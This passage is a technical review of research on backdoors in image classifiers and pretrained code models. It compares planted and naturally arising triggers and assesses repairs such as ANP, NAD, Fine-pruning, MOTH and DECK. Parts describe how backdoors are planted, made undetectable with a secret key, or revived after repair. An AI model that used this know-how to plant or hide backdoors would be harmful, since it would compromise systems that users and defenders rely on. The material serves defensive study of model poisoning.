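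Liu and colleagues also compared how hard injected and inherent backdoors are to repair. They fine-tuned five poisoned and five clean CIFAR-10 models on correctly labeled images containing the triggers they had found, then searched for triggers again. In the poisoned models, the average trigger size the search needed rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, the size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. One would expect this if inherent triggers share features with the ordinary task. But the experiment used only ten models, and Liu and colleagues present the result only as an initial insight.

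Liu and colleagues go further and call natural backdoors inevitable, because classes differ by features and anyone can add the features of one class to an image of another. This argument is convincing when a patch covers most of the picture or when two classes are nearly identical, but less convincing for a small patch that turns a dog into a cat, as the cap on v suggests. They themselves attribute triggers between dissimilar classes to an excess of certain features in the dataset, which better data could reduce.

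### Is a planted trigger different from a natural feature?

The argument so far assumes that planted triggers can be recognised by their effect on the model. But *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there.

In their main example, the backdoor trigger is a hat. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on this data tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. The labels were still correct, and some cats in ordinary photographs do wear hats. A defender who removed the altered images as suspicious would need a reason to keep images with other unusual but genuine features.

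Khaddaj and colleagues also give examples of associations that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". EX-RAY also reports a trigger resembling antlers in a clean CIFAR-10 model, again with "deer" as the target.

These examples illustrate the claim but do not prove it. Khaddaj and colleagues admit that the pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, although they expect that better editing could hide the difference. The claim is also about detecting poisoned training images, and a defender using ANP or NAD doesn't have those images. But this defender has less information, only the finished model and a few clean images, so the problem is unlikely to be easier for them.

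Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to make assumptions, and that each assumption can fail in its own way. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group in the model's activations, but an attacker who knows this can design an attack in which they don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of the hat. Still others assume that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones, which isn't true of some clean-label attacks. ANP's assumption about sensitive neurons and NAD's about fine-tuning can also fail.

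Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how well models classify training examples with the feature when k other such examples are in the training set. A strong feature is one where each further example improves the result a lot. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight poisoned datasets. They then removed the training images that contributed most to the strongest features and trained a new model. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 10.67% and 75.58% to between 83.13% and 85.06%.

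This assumption doesn't help with inherent backdoors because its justification excludes them. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that a model trained without any poisoned images should not respond to the trigger, because otherwise the model would already be compromised. But an inherent trigger does work on a model trained without poisoned images, so there are none to find and remove. Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the planted one instead.

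Ordinary planted backdoors can still be easy to recognise. BAN, the detector based on neuron noise, rarely confused poisoned models with clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues rule out a method that works for every possible trigger without further assumptions. But ANP and NAD need only assumptions that hold for common attacks, so they can remove many injected backdoors. These methods don't help when the model represents a trigger, planted or not, like an ordinary feature.

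### Planted backdoors that look normal

If this explanation is right, some injected backdoors should be hard to remove for the same reason as inherent ones. In one poisoned TrojAI model examined in EX-RAY, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target classes were signs that differed mainly in whether the border was red or white. The trigger's features overlapped so much with the border's that EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. A repair that removed the model's response to red would also have made it harder for the model to tell the two signs apart.

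An attacker can aim for this overlap. Liu and colleagues tested their own method, EX-RAY, on a poisoned model trained with an additional loss that made the activations of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class. EX-RAY still flagged the poisoned model at every attack strength that left the model working. But its false alarm rate on 20 clean models rose from zero at the weakest setting to 65% at the second strongest, where Liu and colleagues considered the method no longer effective. At that setting, the poisoned model's accuracy had fallen from 89% to 82%. At a tenth of that strength, accuracy was 87% and the false alarm rate was 20%.

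In the three-neuron model, such an attack would move the planted rule from d to v. ANP would then have no separate neuron to prune, even though an attacker had planted the backdoor. The repair depends on whether the trigger has its own neurons. Whether the backdoor was planted only roughly predicts this, because training on a few images with an artificial pattern tends to produce such neurons and ordinary training is less likely to. The hat backdoor would be a good test, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not try any repair on it. If ANP removed it, the method would be responding to something about planting itself. If ANP left it in place, the shared-feature explanation would gain support.

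The most extreme case is theoretical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but that anyone with a secret key can cause to misclassify any input by changing the input slightly. Checking that the trainer followed the prescribed procedure would not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can plant one by manipulating the random choices made during training.

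Such a backdoor still differs from an inherent one in that it is useless without the key, whereas anyone with a copy of a clean model can search for an inherent trigger. It also needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, the change is about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. With a million numbers and an ε of 0.1, that is about 4 compared with 1,000.

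The two present the same difficulty for a repair method, however. If the poisoned model looks exactly like a clean one, it cannot have unusually sensitive neurons for ANP to find. Heavy retraining like NAD's might still destroy the backdoor by changing the weights it depends on, but the defender could not check whether it had.

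## What happened when repairs were tested on clean models

There is little direct evidence that inherent backdoors survive ANP and NAD. Tao and colleagues ran one experiment with Fine-pruning on clean models, reported the result in a paragraph and a bar chart, and added one sentence about ANP and NAD. Their reported results fit the shared-feature explanation, but they come from a new-trigger test, whereas the reputation of ANP and NAD rests on original-trigger tests, which are easier to pass. Part of the difference in how injected and inherent backdoors respond to repair may therefore be due to the different tests.

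### Fine-pruning on 20 CIFAR-10 models

Tao and colleagues applied Fine-pruning to the 20 downloaded CIFAR-10 models from their main search, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%. They then searched for triggers on the pruned models and compared the attack success rates with those on the originals. They tested universal and label-specific versions of both Class I triggers, which change few pixels, and Class IV triggers, which shift features such as colour and style.

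The Class I triggers found after pruning worked as well as those found before it. The attack success rate of Class IV triggers fell slightly, with a larger drop on one VGG19 model, but stayed high on almost all the pruned models. Tao and colleagues give no figures for the pruned models, so the size of the drop can only be read from their chart.

Tao and colleagues explain the VGG19 result by saying that this model was less vulnerable to Class IV triggers to begin with. Their tables support this only weakly. The model's best universal triggers reached 75.51% for the colour filter, above the 20-model average of 67.99%, and 83.01% for DFST, below the average of 89.78%. Its best label-specific filter trigger reached 76.60%, which is below the 81.2% mean of the 20 rates in their table. The published average of 68.31% is wrong. The tables record each model's best trigger while the chart shows averages,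 so the VGG19 may also have had several much weaker triggers. Even then, a low starting rate doesn't explain why pruning lowered it further.

The Class I result is close to what one would expect from Fine-pruning's design. In a poisoned model, the method first removes idle neurons, then the backdoor's neurons, and finally neurons needed to classify clean images. A clean model has no planted backdoor neurons, so pruning goes almost directly from idle neurons to useful ones, where the accuracy limit stops it. The pruned model then computes nearly the same function as the original, so a trigger search should find much the same triggers in both.

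The limit on accuracy loss was also strict. In the original Fine-pruning study, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg let accuracy fall by about four percentage points. A defender willing to lose that much might weaken inherent triggers further, as in the invented model where pruning 70 of 100 neurons stopped the trigger but caused the model to misclassify unusual images. Tao and colleagues report results for only one limit.

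Here, too, ASR can miss a partial improvement, because the search accepts any trigger within the size bound and many inherent patches are well below it. If pruning doubled the patch size needed, the ASR could stay the same even though the attack became easier to notice. The EX-RAY experiment described earlier avoided this problem by recording the trigger size needed after the repair.

### One sentence on ANP and NAD

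Tao and colleagues state that they had "similar observations on repaired models" for ANP and NAD, and that they omit the detailed results for lack of space. The wording is almost identical in the 2022 and 2024 versions. In the 2024 version, they refer readers to an online supplement for the attack descriptions, the list of models and the label-specific rates, but not for these results.

The sentence omits the number of models, the trigger types, the settings of the two repairs and the accuracy of the repaired models. It presumably refers to the same procedure as for Fine-pruning, searching for triggers after the repair, though Tao and colleagues don't say this explicitly.

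The settings matter because they determine how mild or severe both methods are. ANP's success against Blend varied widely with its perturbation settings, and NAD's effect depends on the learning rate and on β, the weight of its attention loss. Li and colleagues' NAD settings lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, more than the 2% limit that Tao and colleagues set for Fine-pruning. If Tao and colleagues held NAD to the same limit, they may have tested a milder version than the one that worked on injected backdoors.

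The NAD result is therefore the one most worth publishing. Fine-pruning changes a clean model so little that its failure is unsurprising, and ANP removes some neurons but leaves the rest unaltered. NAD retrains all the weights, heavily disrupting the model before rebuilding it. If a search still finds equally good triggers afterward, the model must have relearned the features behind them, or others just as useful to an attacker. That would strongly support the view that inherent backdoors come from the data.

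There is no particular reason to doubt the sentence. It comes from the researchers who developed the trigger search, who could check it, and it agrees with how the two methods work. They have a mild interest in the outcome because they go on to recommend a different kind of repair that builds on their own earlier work. The sentence supports the claim that working triggers usually remain after ANP and NAD, but not any claim about how much the two repairs lower the ASR or whether one does better than the other.

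### Two tests for two kinds of backdoor

The studies that introduced ANP and NAD planted a backdoor, repaired the model, and measured the attack success rate of the planted trigger. Tao and colleagues started from clean models and searched for triggers after the repair. Because they changed both the kind of backdoor and the kind of test, comparing the two sets of results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

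| Backdoor | Original-trigger test | New-trigger test |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | Fine-pruning, ANP and NAD, on many attacks, mostly with a large fall in ASR | Retraining on triggered images, on five models in EX-RAY |
| Inherent | Five other defences, on clean code models, by Chen and colleagues | Fine-pruning, with a chart, and ANP and NAD, without figures, by Tao and colleagues; retraining on triggered images, on five models in EX-RAY |

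Whether a repair appears to work can depend on the test. After d is pruned, the three-neuron model from the previous section passes the original-trigger test but fails the new-trigger test, because a search would still find the inherent trigger. The repair still achieved its purpose, because the model is now the same as one that nobody had poisoned.

The clean ResNet-18 in Tao and colleagues' collection had a universal patch with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.99%. If ANP restored a poisoned ResNet-18 to exactly that model's state, a new search should find an equally effective patch. A high ASR in a new-trigger test of a poisoned model therefore doesn't show that the planted backdoor remains. One would need to repeat the search on a clean model of the same architecture and compare the two, preferably by the trigger size each requires.

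EX-RAY ran a small experiment that put injected and inherent backdoors through the same test, although the repair was retraining on triggered images rather than ANP or NAD. The repair increased the trigger size needed for an attack much more in the poisoned models than in the clean ones, so the inherent backdoors were harder to remove. This suggests that the type of test doesn't fully explain why inherent backdoors survive repair.

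Tao and colleagues could also have tested, with little extra work, whether the triggers they had already found for the 20 original models still worked on the pruned ones. In their experiments on training settings, triggers often still worked on a ResNet-18 retrained from scratch. NAD changes a model less thoroughly than retraining from random weights does, so many of the original inherent triggers would probably still work after NAD. But the triggers in those experiments came from a search on three models at once, which favours robust triggers, and a trigger fitted to a single model might be easier to disable.

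The right test for a defender depends on which model's weights the attacker has. Someone who planted a backdoor wants their own trigger to work and may never see the repaired model's weights. Exploiting an inherent backdoor requires searching for a trigger using some model's weights. If the defender publishes the repaired model, the attacker can search on it directly, so the new-trigger test is the right one. If the defender repairs a public model and keeps the result private, the attacker can search only on the public copy and hope that the trigger also works on the repaired model. The original-trigger test is then more relevant, and a repair that fails Tao and colleagues' test might still be somewhat useful.

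### Known triggers on clean code models

Chen and colleagues tested defences on clean models, using triggers they had already found. Their models work on program code, and a trigger is a name that replaces a variable or function name. They did not test fine-pruning, ANP or NAD, but their results show how inherent triggers fare in the easier test.

The defences work at different stages. Activation Clustering removes training examples whose activations form a small separate cluster, and KillBadCode removes training examples containing words that make the code unusually hard to predict. DeCE changes the training so the model is less likely to overfit to a trigger. CodePurify removes suspicious names from the model's inputs without changing the model. Unlearning searches for a trigger and then trains the finished model to stop responding to it.

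The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the two target labels, for three models that classify C code as defective or not.

| Model | No defence | Activation Clustering | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.7 | 23.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| CodeT5 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| UniXcoder | 68.1 | 28.7 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 29.1 | 1.2 |

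Three of these defences involve training a new model, so they are partly a test of whether a trigger carries over to it. Chen and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT with various ordinary settings, and the ASR stayed at around 40%. Compared with this ordinary retraining, KillBadCode and DeCE did not help CodeBERT. Activation Clustering lowered the rate, though it had no poisoned examples to remove. It may have removed some of the clean examples behind the association, but the figures are not enough to confirm this.

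Unlearning is the closest of the five to ANP and NAD because it alters a finished model. It nearly eliminated the known triggers in CodeBERT and UniXcoder with no loss of accuracy. Unlike ANP and NAD, it first searches for a trigger and then trains the model against it. Inherent triggers can evidently be removed once they are found, but the test did not show whether a new search on the same model would find others.

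In a second task, code search, the attacker wants a piece of code to appear higher in the results. Chen and colleagues measure this by the code's average position as a percentage of the list, so a higher figure means a weaker trigger. Without a defence, the figure was between 26.5% and 28.1% for the three models. Unlearning raised it to between 46.9% and 49.9%, and the other four defences raised it to between 30.8% and 38.2%. Every defence, including those designed for poisoned data, therefore weakened the known triggers. Unlearning also lowered the usual measure of search quality by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

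These results make it plausible that ANP or NAD would lower the ASR of a known inherent trigger to some extent, but they are weak evidence about image models. The defect detectors were right only 60% to 66% of the time on a task with two possible answers, so they barely meet the condition that a model with a backdoor should otherwise be accurate. A classifier with accuracy that low may be easy to sway in either direction.

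### A low ASR after repair

The original-trigger test can also make a repair look better than it is. Min, Qin and colleagues found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) that injected backdoors often return quickly after a repair cuts their ASR to nearly zero. They retrained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the target label. After this retraining, the ASR of models repaired with ANP rose back to about 82% on average.

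A clean model given the same retraining kept a low ASR, so the few triggered images weren't enough to plant a new backdoor. The repaired models must have retained something that clean models lack. Only one of the six repairs in this first comparison kept the ASR low after the retraining. It fine-tuned the model on images with the attacker's real trigger and their correct labels, which no ordinary defender could do. Min and colleagues also designed their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization, which uses triggers found by search and moves the model further from its poisoned state. It also kept the ASR low after the retraining. NAD was not part of the comparison. ANP's poor result makes sense because it zeroes the weights of some neurons and leaves the rest of the network as the attacker trained it, so retraining can reconnect what remains.

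ANP often disables the trigger of an injected backdoor but leaves much of the underlying backdoor in place. A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor has been removed, and the contrast between injected and inherent backdoors is less sharp than the figures suggest. ANP still has some use, because the attacker in this experiment can retrain the defender's model, and somebody with that much access could plant a backdoor anyway, though more slowly.

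Min and colleagues then tried to revive the backdoor without changing the weights. They trained a small network to produce a faint perturbation for each image, so that the repaired model would respond to the perturbed image as the retrained model did to the original. At first, the perturbations also fooled a clean model. Min and colleagues suspected that these were ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses that any model has, so they added a penalty for perturbations that misled the model repaired with the real trigger, which stood in for a clean one. The new perturbations raised the ASR on repaired models by an average of 66.13% and had little effect on clean models.

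A search on a repaired model can find either the remains of a planted backdoor or a weakness that was there all along, and telling them apart requires a clean reference model. New-trigger tests have the same problem. Tao and colleagues didn't need a reference model for their purpose because their models had been clean from the start.

### Do triggered inputs stand out?

The remaining evidence comes from methods that try to recognise triggered inputs. If inherent triggers changed a model's behaviour in a distinctive way, a repair might be able to use that change. As the previous section described, STRIP and Activation Clustering mostly failed to recognise inherent triggers on clean ImageNet models. For universal patches, Tao and colleagues reported in the 2022 version that STRIP succeeded on only three of 20 models, instead of four, and they don't explain the difference.

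In the STRIP experiment, the search found no universal Class IV trigger for some of the ImageNet models, so STRIP had nothing to detect. Inherent backdoors are common, but not every type exists in every model, or at least the search doesn't always find it.

Neither experiment compared clean models with poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues did, using CodeBERT and 1,000 pieces of code. They recorded the activations in each of the model's 12 layers, with and without a trigger, and plotted them in two dimensions. In the poisoned model, triggered inputs gradually separated from clean ones and formed clear clusters in the later layers. In the clean model, inputs with an inherent trigger stayed mixed with the others throughout.

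They also measured how far a trigger moved the activations on average.

| Trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 0.34 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
| Inherent | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

The injected trigger has little effect until layer 8, where the distance suddenly increases sixfold, as expected if the poisoned model had learned a separate rule that takes over once it recognises the trigger. The inherent trigger causes no such jump. A repair method that targets abnormal responses would therefore have an obvious target in the poisoned model but not in the clean one.

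Injected triggers shift the activations more than inherent ones, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but only from layer 8 onwards. In the first seven layers, the inherent trigger shifts them more. One likely reason is that the injected triggers were short names such as "rb", while the inherent ones were longer names that join several words together. In those layers an inherent trigger is arguably easier to notice, although any longer name might have the same effect.

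A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the injected triggers worked almost every time, while the inherent ones worked on only 18.12% of inputs for one target label and 57.18% for the other. Triggered inputs that don't change the model's answer would naturally stay among the clean ones, whether the trigger was injected or inherent. Some of the mixing may therefore reflect weak triggers instead of shared features. Repeating the measurement with an inherent image trigger that works more than 90% of the time, such as the patch on VGG16, would remove that doubt.

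## What retraining against searched triggers removes

ANP and NAD train only on clean images, so their training doesn't teach a model how to handle the extreme inputs that inherent triggers produce. Model hardening adds such inputs to the training. In *Model Orthogonalization* (2022), Tao, Liu and colleagues proposed MOTH, a hardening method that repeatedly searches for small triggers on the current model and trains the model to classify images correctly despite them. In the 2024 study of inherent backdoors, this kind of hardening was the only repair tested that substantially weakened them.

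### How MOTH works

MOTH takes a trained model, clean or poisoned, and works on one pair of classes at a time:

1. Choose a pair, such as airplane and deer.
2. Search the current model for two small patches, one that makes it classify airplanes as deer and one that does the reverse.
3. Add each patch to clean images of the class it affects, and keep the correct labels.
4. Train the model on a batch containing these images.
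5. Record how much the necessary patch size has grown, choose the next pair and start again.

The process stops when accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. The search resembles the one described earlier, but it looks for the smallest patch that works instead of any patch within a bound.

MOTH has to repeat the search because a model that has learned to resist one patch may still respond to a slightly different one. Patches from the previous round usually still worked on about 40% to 60% of a new batch, so MOTH starts the next search from them. It also trains both directions of a class pair together. When Tao and colleagues trained them separately, the patch needed to turn an airplane into a deer shrank for a while as the patch needed to turn a deer into an airplane grew. Choosing the pairs that were improving fastest, with some random choices, cut training time for one model from 120 minutes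 to 30.

ANP works only if the backdoor neurons stand out from the others, and NAD works only if fine-tuning has already weakened the trigger in the teacher model. MOTH needs only a working trigger that its search can find, whether an attacker planted it or it arose in ordinary training.

In the clean version of the three-neuron model, which has only u and v, capping v at 0.9 would stop the inherent trigger. But the cap raises the cross-entropy loss on the clean T image from 0.15 to 0.18, so training on clean images alone slightly discourages it. On the A image with the inherent trigger, correctly labelled A, the cap cuts the loss from 4.02 to 0.60. Adding such images to the training data therefore strongly favours the cap or something equivalent.

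Retraining against searched triggers fails if the search fails. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports that MOTH was ineffective against an injected backdoor for which its search found no meaningful trigger.

### Class distance

MOTH's measure of success is class distance, the size of the smallest trigger that moves images of class a to class b:

d(a → b) = min over T of E[‖T(x) − x‖]

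Here x is an image of class a, E is the average over such images, and T is any transformation that makes the model classify them as b. The distance from b to a can differ. To estimate these distances, Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse three times on 100 images, looking for a patch that made the model classify 90% of them as the target class, and kept the smallest. This is a new-trigger test that measures trigger size instead of ASR.

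In a normally trained ImageNet model, a patch of about 14 by 14 pixels was enough to turn turtles into birds. Turning dogs into cats took a larger patch, although dogs and cats look more alike than turtles and birds. Tao and colleagues attribute this to low-level features. After they hardened an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the patch sizes needed matched visual similarity better, and the patches showed recognisable content such as the whole body of a bird.

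Over nine clean models, MOTH increased class distance by an average of 119.87% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper's headline figure of 177.63% also includes adversarially trained models and 30 models from the TrojAI competition. In the five models of the main comparison, the average distance rose from 59 to 123 colour values, or from roughly 20 to 41 pixels at three values per pixel. An attacker would need a patch twice as large, but it would still cover about 4% of a 1,024-pixel image.

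MOTH also removed injected backdoors, cutting the average ASR in 59 poisoned TrojAI models from almost 100% to 1%. The best of three other repair methods, one of which was NAD, left it at 26.75%. Tao and colleagues allowed the defender only 5% of the training data in this test. They don't state that limit for the clean models, so hardening those may have required more data than a typical defender has.

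Some distances between classes are small because the task includes similar classes. A TrojAI scanner had wrongly flagged 32 clean models as poisoned, but it flagged only six of those models after hardening. These six had some very similar classes. One model had to distinguish two traffic signs that differed only in a central arrow. MOTH more than doubled the distance between the two signs, but the patch needed to make the model confuse them was still about the size of an injected one.

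### Triggers that cover the whole image

*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended hardening to triggers that cover the whole image and vary with it. Pixel counts can't measure the size of a trigger such as a colour filter, so *DECK* used the distance between encoder features, as with Class IV triggers.

DECK's search works much like the feature-space search described earlier, except that it divides the encoder's features into regions and alters each region separately. The trigger can then tint the centre of a picture dark orange and the edges a lighter shade, as one of the injected filters does. The hardening loop is otherwise similar to MOTH's.

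On a normally trained ImageNet model, DECK found a change of colour tone that made the model classify 96% of fish images as a kind of bird. The new tones resembled those in photographs of the bird, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the model may have overfitted to colour tones. This resemblance is easier to interpret than the unexplained blue patches in the 2024 study, but Tao and colleagues judged it by eye and did not check how strongly the tones predict the bird class in the training data.

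Hardening a model against one kind of trigger can make another kind easier to use. On a ResNet-32 trained to read house numbers, MOTH increased the patch distance by 190.40% but reduced the distance under DECK's measure by 23.90%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse finds patches of very few pixels on this dataset, so MOTH trains the model against changes quite unlike those a filter makes.

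### Figures for ANP and NAD on clean models

The 2024 study gave no figures for ANP and NAD. The MOTH and DECK papers partly fill that gap by comparing repairs on the same five clean models, three trained on CIFAR-10 and two on house numbers. The table gives average changes. Neural Cleanse, used here as a repair, searches for a trigger once and retrains the model on images carrying it. Universal adversarial training uses perturbations that each work on many images.

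| Method | Change in patch distance | Change in feature distance | Loss of accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Not tested | +1.58% | 1.66 |
| NAD | −4.59% | +1.57% | 2.00 |
| Neural Cleanse | +7.60% | +0.22% | 1.16 |
| Universal adversarial training | +20.80% | +1.62% | 1.49 |
| MOTH | +112.88% | −0.27% | 0.91 |
| DECK | Not tested | +63.89% | 1.44 |

On average, ANP and NAD barely changed the size of the trigger needed. NAD's effect on patches ranged from a 25.17% decrease on VGG19 to a 4.84% increase on ResNet-20. On four more clean models, it increased patch distance by an average of 5.13%. These results agree with the single sentence in the 2024 study, and Tao and colleagues explain them similarly.

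NAD changes all the weights, as MOTH does, yet it hardly increased the patch distance. This suggests that the retraining data matters more than how many weights the repair can change. The result for Neural Cleanse suggests that one round of trigger search is not enough either.

Tao and colleagues also measured distance with the ABS scanner on one CIFAR-10 model. NAD increased the distance by 42.97% when measured with ABS and by 4.35% when measured with Neural Cleanse, so the size of its effect evidently depends on the search. NAD also lowered the model's accuracy by 4.41 points.

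The DECK paper also charts attack success rates (ASRs) for a clean ResNet-20. DECK's own trigger had an ASR of about 80% on the original model and "more than 40%" after NAD, ANP or Neural Cleanse. If the rate after ANP or NAD was close to 40%, the repair roughly halved it, which is a larger effect than the later study's wording implies. ANP and NAD each changed the same model's average feature distance by less than 0.3%. This may be because the distance is measured on images that the trigger causes the model to misclassify, so a trigger can become less reliable without becoming larger. These figures suggest that a trigger of about the same size usually remains after ANP or NAD, but it may work on fewer images.

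### Hardening against two classes of inherent trigger

In the 2024 study, Tao and colleagues kept MOTH's training loop but replaced its search with their own. They made two hardened versions of one CIFAR-10 model, one trained against Class I patches and the other against Class IV triggers. They tested both versions with six types of trigger, presumably by searching again. All figures are percentages.

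| | Original model | Hardened with Class I patches | Hardened with Class IV triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07 | 91.04 | 92.02 |
| Patch ASR | 94.99 | 26.93 | 82.12 |
| Dynamic ASR | 75.36 | 11.48 | 52.86 |
| Input-aware ASR | 21.02 | 9.56 | 13.04 |
| Composite ASR | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Filter ASR | 47.56 | 35.93 | 0.00 |
| DFST ASR | 89.87 | 73.28 | 35.83 |

Training on patches also nearly eliminated dynamic triggers. The table doesn't state whether these are universal triggers. If they are, an ASR of 11.48% is about what a trigger with no effect would score on CIFAR-10. The filter's 0.00% is lower than a trigger with no effect should score, which may mean that the search found no valid filter.

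Hardening reduces accuracy by a small but not negligible amount. Tao and colleagues describe the loss as less than 2%, but their table shows a loss of 2.03 percentage points for patch training. The share of clean images the model misclassified rose from 6.93% to 8.96%, a relative increase of about 29%.

These results support part of the low-level feature explanation. Training on patches also protected against dynamic triggers, which would not happen if each trigger exploited a separate flaw. Accuracy fell only modestly, so the model can classify ordinary images without its extreme response to a patch. It may still use the underlying feature at normal strength, as the three-neuron model does with the cap on v.

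Tao and colleagues go further and say that hardening removes many of the low-level features the model had overfitted to. They did not measure any features, and the model might instead have learned to ignore small areas that don't match the rest of the picture. That would protect it from patches and dynamic triggers even if it still used the same colours and textures elsewhere. Training another copy on random patches of the same size, with correct labels, would help distinguish the two explanations.

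The trigger classes explain the results only roughly. Training on Class IV triggers lowered the ASR of dynamic triggers by 22.5 points, a larger drop than patch training produced for either Class IV trigger. Triggers in both classes may rely on some of the same features, or any retraining of this kind may make the model somewhat more stable. With only one model tested, it is hard to tell. The composite result is expected if composite triggers work by showing real features of the target class.

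### Ordinary adversarial training

Unlike hardening, adversarial training computes a separate small change for each image. The five adversarially trained ImageNet models that Tao and colleagues tested were ResNet-50s, each trained against perturbations up to a different L2 budget, ε. The necessary patch exceeded the size limit only at the largest budget, ε = 5, and training at that budget lowered accuracy by almost 20 points.

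The size of the perturbations helps explain why small budgets have so little effect. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an L2 norm of about 19, nearly four times the largest budget in the experiment. A model can therefore be stable against every perturbation used in training and still be vulnerable to this patch.

A larger budget did not always help against Class IV triggers. The model with ε = 1, which had an accuracy of 70.43%, resisted them better than the model with ε = 3.

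The MOTH paper compares MOTH with adversarial training more directly. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, adversarial training raised patch distance from 53 to 210 but cut accuracy from 91.52% to 74.87%. MOTH raised the distance only to 110 but kept accuracy at 90.34%. On the ResNet-32 for house numbers, MOTH did better on both measures, with a distance of 161 compared with 78 and an accuracy of 94.49% compared with 92.94%. Adversarial training can therefore make patches much harder to find, but it also has to protect the model from changes tailored to each image, which no single trigger could make. MOTH doesn't train against those changes, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that its models may still be vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

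### Repairs that use adversarial examples as stand-ins

Several newer methods for removing injected backdoors also train on adversarial examples, using them in place of the unknown trigger. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) inserts one small trainable layer into the suspect model and leaves all the original weights fixed. The layer is meant to block the trigger's features and let the rest through.

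To train the layer, an earlier version of the method perturbs a clean image towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. It then adjusts the layer so that the model classifies both the clean and the perturbed image correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that this works poorly when that class is not the attacker's target. The class-conditional version therefore uses the suspect model's own prediction, which is the target label if the input carries a working trigger. In the simplest form, the defender trains one layer per class and uses the layer that matches the prediction.

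Zhu and colleagues designed the method for models an attacker has tampered with, and whether it removes inherent backdoors is an open question. The training steps don't require a planted trigger, because clean models also have adversarial examples. In this respect, the method is closer to MOTH than to ANP or NAD.

However, the results for adversarial training are a reason for caution. If the perturbations are small and specific to each image, the new layer may not learn to counter a large patch or a colour filter. I-BAU, another repair that Zhu and colleagues mention, uses perturbations shared by many images, which resemble a trigger more closely. But universal adversarial training, which also uses shared perturbations, increased patch distance by only 20.80% in the five clean models, and feature distance hardly at all. It trained models from scratch with untargeted perturbations under an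 L∞ bound, so a targeted repair could do better. Measuring class distance in a clean model before and after adding the layer would test this directly, provided the second search runs through the new layer too.
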